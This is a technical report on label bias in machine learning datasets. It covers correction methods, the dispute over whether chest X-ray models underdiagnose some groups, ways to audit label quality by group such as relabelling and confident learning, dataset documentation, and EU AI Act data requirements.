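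They tested this correction on labels with asymmetric errors that differed between women and men. On Adult, an ordinary model trained with equalised odds had a gap of 8.4 points between the sexes when measured against correct labels, and the corrected model had a gap of 1.5. On a much smaller set of German credit records, the correction increased the gap from 2.7 to 11.8 points. The correction can also do harm when the labels don't need it. On the original Adult labels, it increased the gap from 0.5 to 3.5 points and reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0%.

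Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, correct for label bias without estimating error rates. They assume that annotators try to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the truth as the annotators' bias allows. If this bias constrains how often each group gets a positive label, it multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in the group. For example, if it halves the odds that a woman gets the label "ill", giving each woman labelled "ill" twice the weight of each woman labelled "healthy" restores the original odds.

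The factor is unknown, so their algorithm searches for it. It trains a model, measures how far the model is from satisfying a chosen fairness constraint, adjusts the weights accordingly and trains again. It doesn't change the labels, which may matter legally because a court could regard altered labels as falsified data.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on MNIST's handwritten digits, whose correct labels are known, by changing 20% of the training labels to "2". Ordinary training then reached 88.2% accuracy and their method 96.2%, compared with 97.9% for training on the correct labels. But they set the algorithm's target for the share of twos at 10%, and a developer rarely knows the true rate of a disease in each group so precisely.

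They also applied the method to a bank's marketing data, divided into five age groups. The violation of equal opportunity fell from 0.145 to 0.043, while the error rate rose only from 9.41% to 9.48%. Both scores are based on the bank's own labels, so they don't show whether the model came closer to the truth.

Results on medical images are less encouraging. *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of ten methods for reducing unfairness on nine medical datasets, in which none was significantly better than ordinary training.

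### Do chest X-ray models underdiagnose women and the young?

A dispute about chest X-ray models centers on the difficulty of judging a model with flawed labels. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, and compared detection rates by recorded sex and age. On MIMIC-CXR, the detection rate was lower for women than for men for 10 of 13 labels, and the average gap across all 14 labels was 7 percentage points. The average gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups was 25 points. Detection rates were most often below average for people under 40 and most often above average for people aged 60 to 80. On ChestX-ray14, the age pattern was reversed.

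In 2021, a team with the same lead author published a study in *Nature Medicine* of how often models predict "No Finding" for patients whose labels record a disease. According to Xu and colleagues, the study concluded that the models underdiagnosed women, Black patients and poorer patients more often. Young patients were also underdiagnosed more often. The team suggested that the models reproduce, and perhaps amplify, underdiagnosis by doctors.

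Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, object that the labels cannot support this conclusion. The study they criticise split each dataset at random, so if doctors underdiagnosed some groups in the training data, they did so in the test data too. A model that copied the doctors' errors might then show no gap, while a fair model that identified the overlooked patients might show one because its predictions would differ from the labels. Interpreting the gaps requires assuming that the test labels are largely correct. But then the training labels would be too, and the model could not have learned underdiagnosis from them.

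They offer another explanation for the age gap. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 have the label "No Finding", depending on ethnicity, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. The study used the same threshold for everyone to turn the models' probabilities into diagnoses. When groups differ this much in how often they are ill, a single threshold is likely to produce different error rates. Developers can correct that with separate thresholds or weights, but correcting systematic mislabelling requires new labels.

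These data cannot show where a gap comes from, but missed diagnoses by doctors are unlikely to create a false gap in the underdiagnosis rate. The rate counts only patients whose labels record a disease, so it leaves out ill patients whom doctors overlooked, who are labelled "No Finding". Leaving them out would make a fair model look worse only if they were easier to diagnose than the patients whom doctors recognised as ill, which is improbable. If the model overlooks the same patients as the doctors, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

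Errors in the opposite direction threaten the claim more. When a healthy patient has a disease label and the model correctly predicts "No Finding", the test counts this as underdiagnosis. In the small check by Johnson and colleagues, the CheXpert program failed to assign "No Finding" to 4 of 30 normal reports (13%).

Suppose that 13% of healthy patients at every age are mislabeled as ill, that 60% of young and 20% of old patients are healthy, and that a model predicts "No Finding" for 85% of healthy and 10% of ill patients. The measured underdiagnosis rate would be about 22% for the young and 12% for the old, although the true rate is 10% for both. Label errors could thus explain much of an age gap of this size, but the 13% estimate comes from only 30 reports.

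The radiologist's check of 1,200 "No Finding" labels cannot settle this for age or sex, because it did not include healthy patients labelled with a disease. If women and men were equally likely to be healthy and to be mislabelled, the gap between the sexes would need another explanation.

Bernhardt and colleagues' argument also does not settle whether the models harm patients. Even if every label is correct, a model can underdiagnose young people because of its threshold or because its training data included too few of them. Bernhardt and colleagues say they are not suggesting the models are fair.

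Labels that radiologists make from the images could help resolve the dispute, but the test set needs to be large. Irvin and colleagues had radiologists annotate 500 CheXpert studies. If the ages in those studies match those in the whole dataset, about 70 of the patients are under 40, and fewer than 60 of those have a disease label. An underdiagnosis rate of 20% among so few people would be uncertain by about 10 points either way, which is as large as the false gap in the example above.

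## Methods for auditing label quality by group

The most direct way to check whether labels are less accurate for one group is to relabel some of the data. An auditor draws a random sample of items from each group, has experts label them without seeing the recorded labels, and compares how often the recorded labels are wrong across groups. Because experts are expensive, researchers also use models to find likely errors.

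### Relabelling a random sample

The sample has to be large enough to tell a real difference from chance. The standard formula for comparing two error rates is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To compare label error rates between two groups, an auditor needs about n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² items from each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the expected error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. For error rates of 8% and 16%, n is about 255. For 5% and 7%, it is about 2,200. With only 100 items per group and an error rate of 8% in one of them, the auditor could reliably detect a difference only if the other group's rate were at least about 22%.

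When one group is small, auditing more items from the larger group only slightly improves the chance of detecting a difference in label quality. Suppose 16% of children's labels and 8% of adults' labels are wrong. Auditing 100 labels from each group gives about a 42% chance of detecting the difference. Auditing 100 children's labels and 2,000 adults' labels raises it to about 58%.

Each item should come from a different person, because the labels for several scans of one patient often share the same error. If that is impossible, the auditor can calculate uncertainty from the number of people instead of the number of items.

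A random sample may contain too few items with a rare label. If 5% of the women in a dataset have the label "ill", a sample of 255 women includes only about 13 of them. The auditor can instead sample each label separately and weight each error rate by the number of women with that label. Suppose 100 women have the label "ill" and 1,900 have the label "healthy". Experts check 100 of each and find 10 wrong "ill" labels and 2 wrong "healthy" labels. The estimated total is 10 + 1,900 × 2% = 48 wrong labels, or 2.4%. An estimated 38 of these belong to ill women with the label "healthy", so an audit of only the "ill" labels would miss most of the errors.

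### Blinding and the experts' own errors

Experts who see the recorded label tend to keep it, which makes the measured error rate too low. As with the breast tumours, the effect may be stronger for a group whose images are harder to label.

Experts should also see the items from different groups in mixed order. If they relabel all the women first and the men a month later, a change in their standards will look like a difference between the sexes. Hiding the subject's age and sex can prevent stereotypes from influencing the new labels, but it is impossible with photographs of faces and sometimes unwise with medical scans, because doctors need a patient's age to interpret some findings. If an expert's label differs from the recorded one, another expert can choose between the two without knowing which is which.

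Experts also make mistakes. Suppose there are two possible labels, the recorded label is wrong with probability e, the expert's is wrong with probability r, and the errors are independent. The two labels will then disagree with probability e(1 − r) + r(1 − e). If 8% of the recorded labels are wrong in both groups, but the experts are wrong about 5% of young patients and 10% of old ones, an audit that counts every disagreement as a label error will measure error rates of 12.2% and 16.4%. The gap comes entirely from the experts' mistakes. Having two experts label each item independently would show that they disagree more often about the old patients.

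Penquitt and colleagues checked their own reference labels after relabelling the pedestrians in KITTI's street scenes. From a random sample of 200 images, they estimated that the new labels missed about 0.5% of pedestrians and that about 0.8% of the boxes were duplicates. Three experts also judged whether each of 200 boxes showed a pedestrian, answering "clearly", "maybe" or "no". The crowd workers' answers gave the "maybe" boxes an average probability of 0.48 of showing a pedestrian, so the workers were unsure about the same boxes as the experts.

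The number of label errors found in an audit depends on what counts as an error. Penquitt and colleagues found 228 overlooked pedestrians when they included every figure with a probability of at least 50%, but only 97 when they required 80%. An auditor should choose the rule before seeing the results by group, since a different threshold could widen or narrow the gap between groups.

Quick relabelling can make a dataset worse. In the same study, asking 11 people "Is it a pedestrian?" took 38 seconds of work per box and introduced several hundred new errors. The full procedure, with more precise questions and extra answers for disputed boxes, took 125 seconds per box. At that rate, checking 255 boxes in each of two groups would take about 18 hours of work.

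### Why checking only suspect labels misleads

Many audits save money by having people check only the labels that a model has flagged as suspect. This finds errors quickly but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. Under one set of criteria, Penquitt and colleagues knew of 330 pedestrians whom the original KITTI labels had omitted or boxed badly. One of their models could find at most 260 of these, and another only 186 (56%). Under looser criteria, which included people who appear very small in the images, up to 66% of the errors went undetected.

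The audit may miss more errors in one group than in another. Suppose annotators overlooked 100 children and 100 adults in a set of street scenes. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed 44% of children and 24% of adults on average. A similar detector would find 56 of the overlooked children and 76 of the overlooked adults, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that annotators overlooked adults more often.

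A list of suspect labels is still useful if the auditor also checks a random sample of the labels that the model did not flag. Suppose a model flags 200 of the 2,000 labels for women, and experts find errors in half of the flagged labels and in 2% of the sample of unflagged ones. The estimate is 100 + 36 = 136 wrong labels, or 6.8%. An auditor who checked only the flagged labels would report 5%.

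### Confident learning step by step

Confident learning is a common way to produce a list of likely label errors. It begins by dividing the dataset into parts, for example five. A model trains on four parts and predicts the labels in the fifth, and this repeats until every item has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Otherwise the model could have memorised the wrong labels.

The method then sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for "ill" is the average probability of "ill" that the model gives to items labelled "ill". A single threshold for all classes would work badly, because models are usually less sure about some classes than others.

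Finally, the method flags an item if the model's probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold. This invented example has eight X-rays:

| X-ray | Recorded label | Probability of "ill" | Probability of "healthy" | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ill | 0.9 | 0.1 | No |
| B | Ill | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
| C | Ill | 0.4 | 0.6 | No |
| D | Ill | 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| E | Healthy | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
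| F | Healthy | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
| G | Healthy | 0.3 | 0.7 | No |
| H | Healthy | 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes |

The threshold for "ill" is the average of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, which is 0.55. The threshold for "healthy" is the average of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, which is 0.70. The method flags X-ray D because its label is "ill" but its probability of "healthy" is above 0.70. It flags X-ray H because its label is "healthy" but its probability of "ill" is above 0.55. X-ray C is also labeled "ill" and has a higher probability of "healthy", but that probability is only 0.6, so the method does not flag it.

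An auditor can compare groups by the share of labels flagged in each, but that share can mislead if the model is less confident about one group. Suppose an 85-year-old patient's label is wrong, and the model, which is unsure about very old patients, gives a probability of 0.5 for "ill". The method would not flag the label, although it would flag the same error if the model were confident in the correct label.

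Parikh and colleagues tested how much the method depends on a model's overall confidence by making all of the model's predictions more or less confident. This moved one threshold from 0.98 to 0.63, but the number of flagged pixels stayed at 18.86 million. However, they changed the confidence for women and men alike, so the test does not cover a model that is less confident about one group.

Some labels flagged as errors are correct, and in Northcutt and colleagues' test sets about half were. If 10% of the labels are flagged in each of two groups, but 70% of the flags are right in one and 30% in the other, the detected errors make up 7% of the first group's labels and 3% of the second's.

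### Confident learning for outlines

For outlines of organs or faces, Parikh and colleagues apply the same method to every pixel, with "inside" and "outside" as the two classes. They summarise the flagged pixels in each image with two measures:

label error rate = flagged pixels / pixels inside the recorded or the predicted outline

directional rate = (flagged pixels inside the recorded outline − flagged pixels outside it) / the same total

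Each rate is divided by the pixels in the two outlines because most of an image is usually background, so dividing by the whole image would make every rate tiny. The rates are then averaged over all images in a group, so that each image counts equally. The ratio of the two groups' label error rates shows where the suspected errors are concentrated.

The directional rate ranges from −1 to 1. A negative value suggests that annotators drew the outlines too small, and a positive value suggests that they drew them too large. Suppose a recorded outline covers 80 pixels and the predicted outline covers the same 80 and 20 more. If the model is confident about 15 of the extra pixels, the label error rate is 15% and the directional rate is −15%. If the recorded outline has the right size but sits too far to the left, pixels are flagged on both sides, so the label error rate is high but the directional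 rate is close to zero.

Parikh and colleagues tested the method on CelebAMask-HQ, the face photographs in which they had shrunk some of the women's outlines. The label error rate for men stayed between 2.7% and 3.3%. For women, it rose from 3.1% with the original outlines to 9.3% with a quarter of them shrunk and 15.0% with half shrunk. At that level, the women's directional rate was −6.1%, which correctly indicates outlines that are too small. When the researchers enlarged the outlines instead, the directional rate was +1.1%.

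Some of the flags were wrong even in this favourable test. Half of the women's outlines had been shrunk and no outlines had been enlarged, but 39 million flagged pixels still indicated outlines that were too large, compared with 86 million that indicated outlines that were too small. The model had probably learned to draw women's faces a little too small, so it flagged the edges of some correct outlines as excess.

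The researchers also applied the method to two collections of skin images with natural labels. In IMA++, the label error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin, a ratio of 1.96, and the directional rate suggested that annotators had drawn the outlines for darker skin too small. ISIC also had a higher rate for darker skin. Neither collection has verified outlines, so the differences could come from worse labels, harder images or different drawing styles. Both comparisons group images by estimated skin tone, not by sex or age.

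Organ size is another possible cause. If an annotator draws a circle with a radius one pixel too short, the label error rate is about 10% when the true radius is 20 pixels and 19% when it is 10. The measure therefore penalises small organs, as the Dice score does.

### Training around biased outlines

Parikh and colleagues also propose a way to train a better model without correcting the labels. An outlining model turns an image into internal features and then draws the outline from them. Their version has a separate set of adjustments to the features for each group. During training, it applies the women's adjustments to women and the men's to men, so the adjustments capture the difference in drawing style. After training, it applies the men's adjustments to everyone, so it outlines women in the men's style and does not need to know a new person's gender.

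With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the repair reduced the true gap between men and women from 5.5 to 0.5 percentage points. With all of them shrunk, it reduced the gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points. Standard fairness constraints left the gap almost unchanged in the first case, at 5.6 to 5.8 points. A developer who evaluated the repaired model against the recorded outlines would still have rejected it, because the gap measured that way rose slightly, from 11.5 to 12.0 points.

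The method assumes that one group has cleaner labels and that the developer knows which. Parikh and colleagues tested an automatic version that chooses the group with the smaller average training error in the first few rounds. In their face experiments, it chose correctly whenever one group had cleaner labels. But a group's training error is also smaller when its images are easier. In the breast scans, where models outline older women's tumours more accurately, this rule would probably choose the older women even if both groups' labels were equally good.

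Simpler remedies did better than the repair method in a smaller experiment with 8,000 training images. The repair method reduced the gap from 10.7 to 6.4 points, while a model trained only on the 2,949 men had a gap of 1.3. Continuing the training with a small set of correct outlines reduced the gap to 0.5, though the paper gives the size of this set as 200 in one place and 1,000 in another. Training on one group would be risky for organs that differ between the sexes, but the result with correct outlines suggests that the labels experts make during an audit could also be used for further training.

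### When the model has learned the bias

Any method that uses a trained model to search for label errors will miss biased labels if the model has learned the bias. Dividing the data into parts does not help, because the bias is in every part.

The table shows how this happened in the face experiment. For the second column, Parikh and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the recorded outlines, as an ordinary auditor would. For the other two columns, they compared the predictions with the correct outlines.

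| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Overall error rate, recorded outlines | Women's error rate, correct outlines | Men's error rate, correct outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| 75% | 6.2% | 15.4% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 3.1% | 18.4% | 2.2% |

When a quarter of the women's outlines were too small, the model learned mostly from the correct ones, so the small ones stood out. When all of them were too small, the model learned to draw every woman's face too small, and its predictions matched the labels. The audit reported almost as few errors as it had for the original dataset, and only the comparison with correct outlines revealed the problem.

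Audits can also miss bias that affects both groups. In another experiment, Parikh and colleagues simulated four annotators, three of whom drew outlines too small by different amounts. As a result, 85% of the women's outlines and 65% of the men's were wrong. The true gap in the model's performance was 8.9 points, but the ratio of label error rates was 0.98, which suggests no difference between the groups.

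An audit method can flag a correct label because the case is hard, as Quality Sentinel may do with diseased organs. A group with more hard cases will then have more flags, so experts have to relabel some of the flagged cases to separate hard cases from bad labels.

### An audit of 35,838 brain scans

*OpenBrain* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret differences between groups in the flags raised by automatic quality checks. The dataset contains 35,838 MRI scans from 607 public collections, with the brain's regions outlined by software. The researchers ran seven automatic checks on each scan, but nobody corrected the outlines scan by scan. Three checks detect implausible shapes, such as regions outside the brain or of unusual size, and one measures how much the brightness varies within each region. The other three compare the outlines of three different models.

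The researchers converted each result to a percentile and averaged the seven percentiles into a risk score. They marked the quarter of scans with the highest scores as "flagged" and the quarter with the lowest as "high confidence". They tested the score on three other collections that had reference outlines. Keeping only the lowest-risk quarter of the scans raised the average Dice score by 1.3, 3.7 and 1.5 points, so the risk score contains some information about quality.

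The two sets of scans came from different people:

| | High confidence | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average age, where known | 26.6 | 32.0 |
| Men | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| Women | 52.0% | 35.0% |
| Sex missing | 24.3% | 26.2% |
| Age missing | 31.7% | 40.4% |
| Philips or GE scanner | 10.1% | 31.1% |
| Weaker scanner (1.5 tesla) | 1.3% | 8.9% |

Among scans with a recorded sex, men make up 31% of the high-confidence set and 53% of the flagged set. Ages also vary more in the flagged set, with a standard deviation of 18.4 years against 9.2 in the high-confidence set. This wider spread is consistent with the higher risk scores found for people under 18 and over 65.

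The researchers call this a reliability audit and decline to draw a conclusion about fairness. Age is missing for more than a third of the scans, and the flagged scans more often came from different types of scanner. If some hospitals with older machines also scanned more men or older people, the type of scanner could explain the whole difference.

The checks may also favour typical brains. One counts the regions whose volume is unusual compared with other scans, mostly from the same collection. Men's brains are larger on average, and brains shrink with age, so in a collection of mostly young women, a perfectly outlined brain of an old man could fail this check. Comparing men and women of similar age from the same collection and scanner would remove much of the confounding, and the published scores are enough to do this. Expert outlines for a random sample would still be needed to show whether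 one group's labels are worse.

Filtering for better labels can leave a group with too few examples, even if the labels are equally good for everyone. Models trained on 1,000 low-risk scans scored 3.2 to 3.7 Dice points higher than models trained on 1,000 random ones, so users have a good reason to filter the data. But keeping only the high-confidence quarter reduces the share of men from 45% to 31% of the scans with a recorded sex.

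### The methods compared

The table includes methods from earlier sections.

| Method | What it needs | What it detects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind relabelling of a random sample | Experts and hundreds or thousands of items per group | The rate and direction of label errors | Small gaps need very large samples, and experts' own errors may differ between groups |
| Confident learning | A model trained on the same data, and people to check the flags | Labels that conflict with a confident prediction | It overlooks bias that the model has learned and flags hard cases |
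| Confident learning for outlines | The same, and each subject's group | Where outlines are suspect, and whether they are too large or too small | The same, and small objects get higher error rates |
| Quality Sentinel | A model trained to predict Dice scores | Organ outlines that are probably bad | It may be less accurate for one sex or for diseased organs |
| OpenBrain's checks | Several outlining models | Implausible shapes and disagreement between models | It may flag unusual brains and scanners, and it misses errors that all the models share |
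| Comparing faces that make the same muscle movements | A program that measures the movements | Emotion labels that differ between women and men with similar expressions | The program may make different errors for each group |
| Ranking training labels by their influence on a group | A simple model and correct test labels | Labels that most affect the model's calibration for that group | Biased test labels make correct training labels look harmful |
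| Multilevel regression | Every annotator's labels, age and gender | Differences between groups of annotators | It needs many annotators and cannot show whose labels are right |

Relabelling is the only method here that measures label errors directly. The others are most useful for deciding where to spend the experts' time. An auditor with a small budget might have experts relabel 255 random items per group and use confident learning to find more errors to correct.

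### What a dataset should document

Outsiders can audit a dataset more easily if its makers publish each annotator's label instead of only the final one. IMA++, for example, has 17,684 outlines of skin lesions by 16 annotators, and 2,394 of its images have two to five outlines each. It also records which annotator and tool produced each outline and how skilled the reviewer was. An auditor can check whether one group's images went more often to less skilled reviewers, or whether annotators disagree more about that group's images.

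A data card is a structured summary of a dataset for people deciding whether to use it. Pushkarna and colleagues developed the format with 12 teams at Google, which wrote 22 cards. Their template covers 31 themes, including how annotators made the labels and any fairness evaluations. In a study, 30 Google experts could not name an example of excellent documentation but quickly found bad examples. They considered a dataset's known gaps as important as its known contents. For example, a card is more useful if it notes that nobody checked the labels of patients over 80.

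To document label quality by group, a card should give the number of relabelled items in each group, the error rates in both directions and their uncertainty. It should also indicate whether the experts saw the recorded labels. The datasheet for *OpenBrain*, a similar document, gives the researchers' reasons for excluding 2,620 scans, and a separate table shows how many scans lack an age or sex. With this information, readers can see that the age difference proves little.

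### What EU law will require

Some of this will become a legal duty in the European Union. The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's *Article 10* (European Commission) requires developers to manage their training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose, including how they annotate, label and clean the data and what they assume the data measure.

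Article 10 also requires the data to fit the system's purpose, be representative enough and, as far as possible, be "free of errors and complete", as quoted in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025). A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, makes clear that this includes the labels, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The article sets no maximum error rate or method for comparing groups, but it requires developers to look for and correct biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. Labels that are much worse for older patients could create such a bias.

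Checking for bias can require sensitive data about the people in a dataset. *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extends this permission to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use them. EU data protection law does not classify age and sex as sensitive, but it does classify health data that way, so the provision matters most for medical datasets.

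The amendment postponed these rules on training data, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

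The duties fall on the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, rather than on the makers of a public dataset. A company that trains a diagnostic tool on public scans will therefore be responsible for the quality of labels it did not make.
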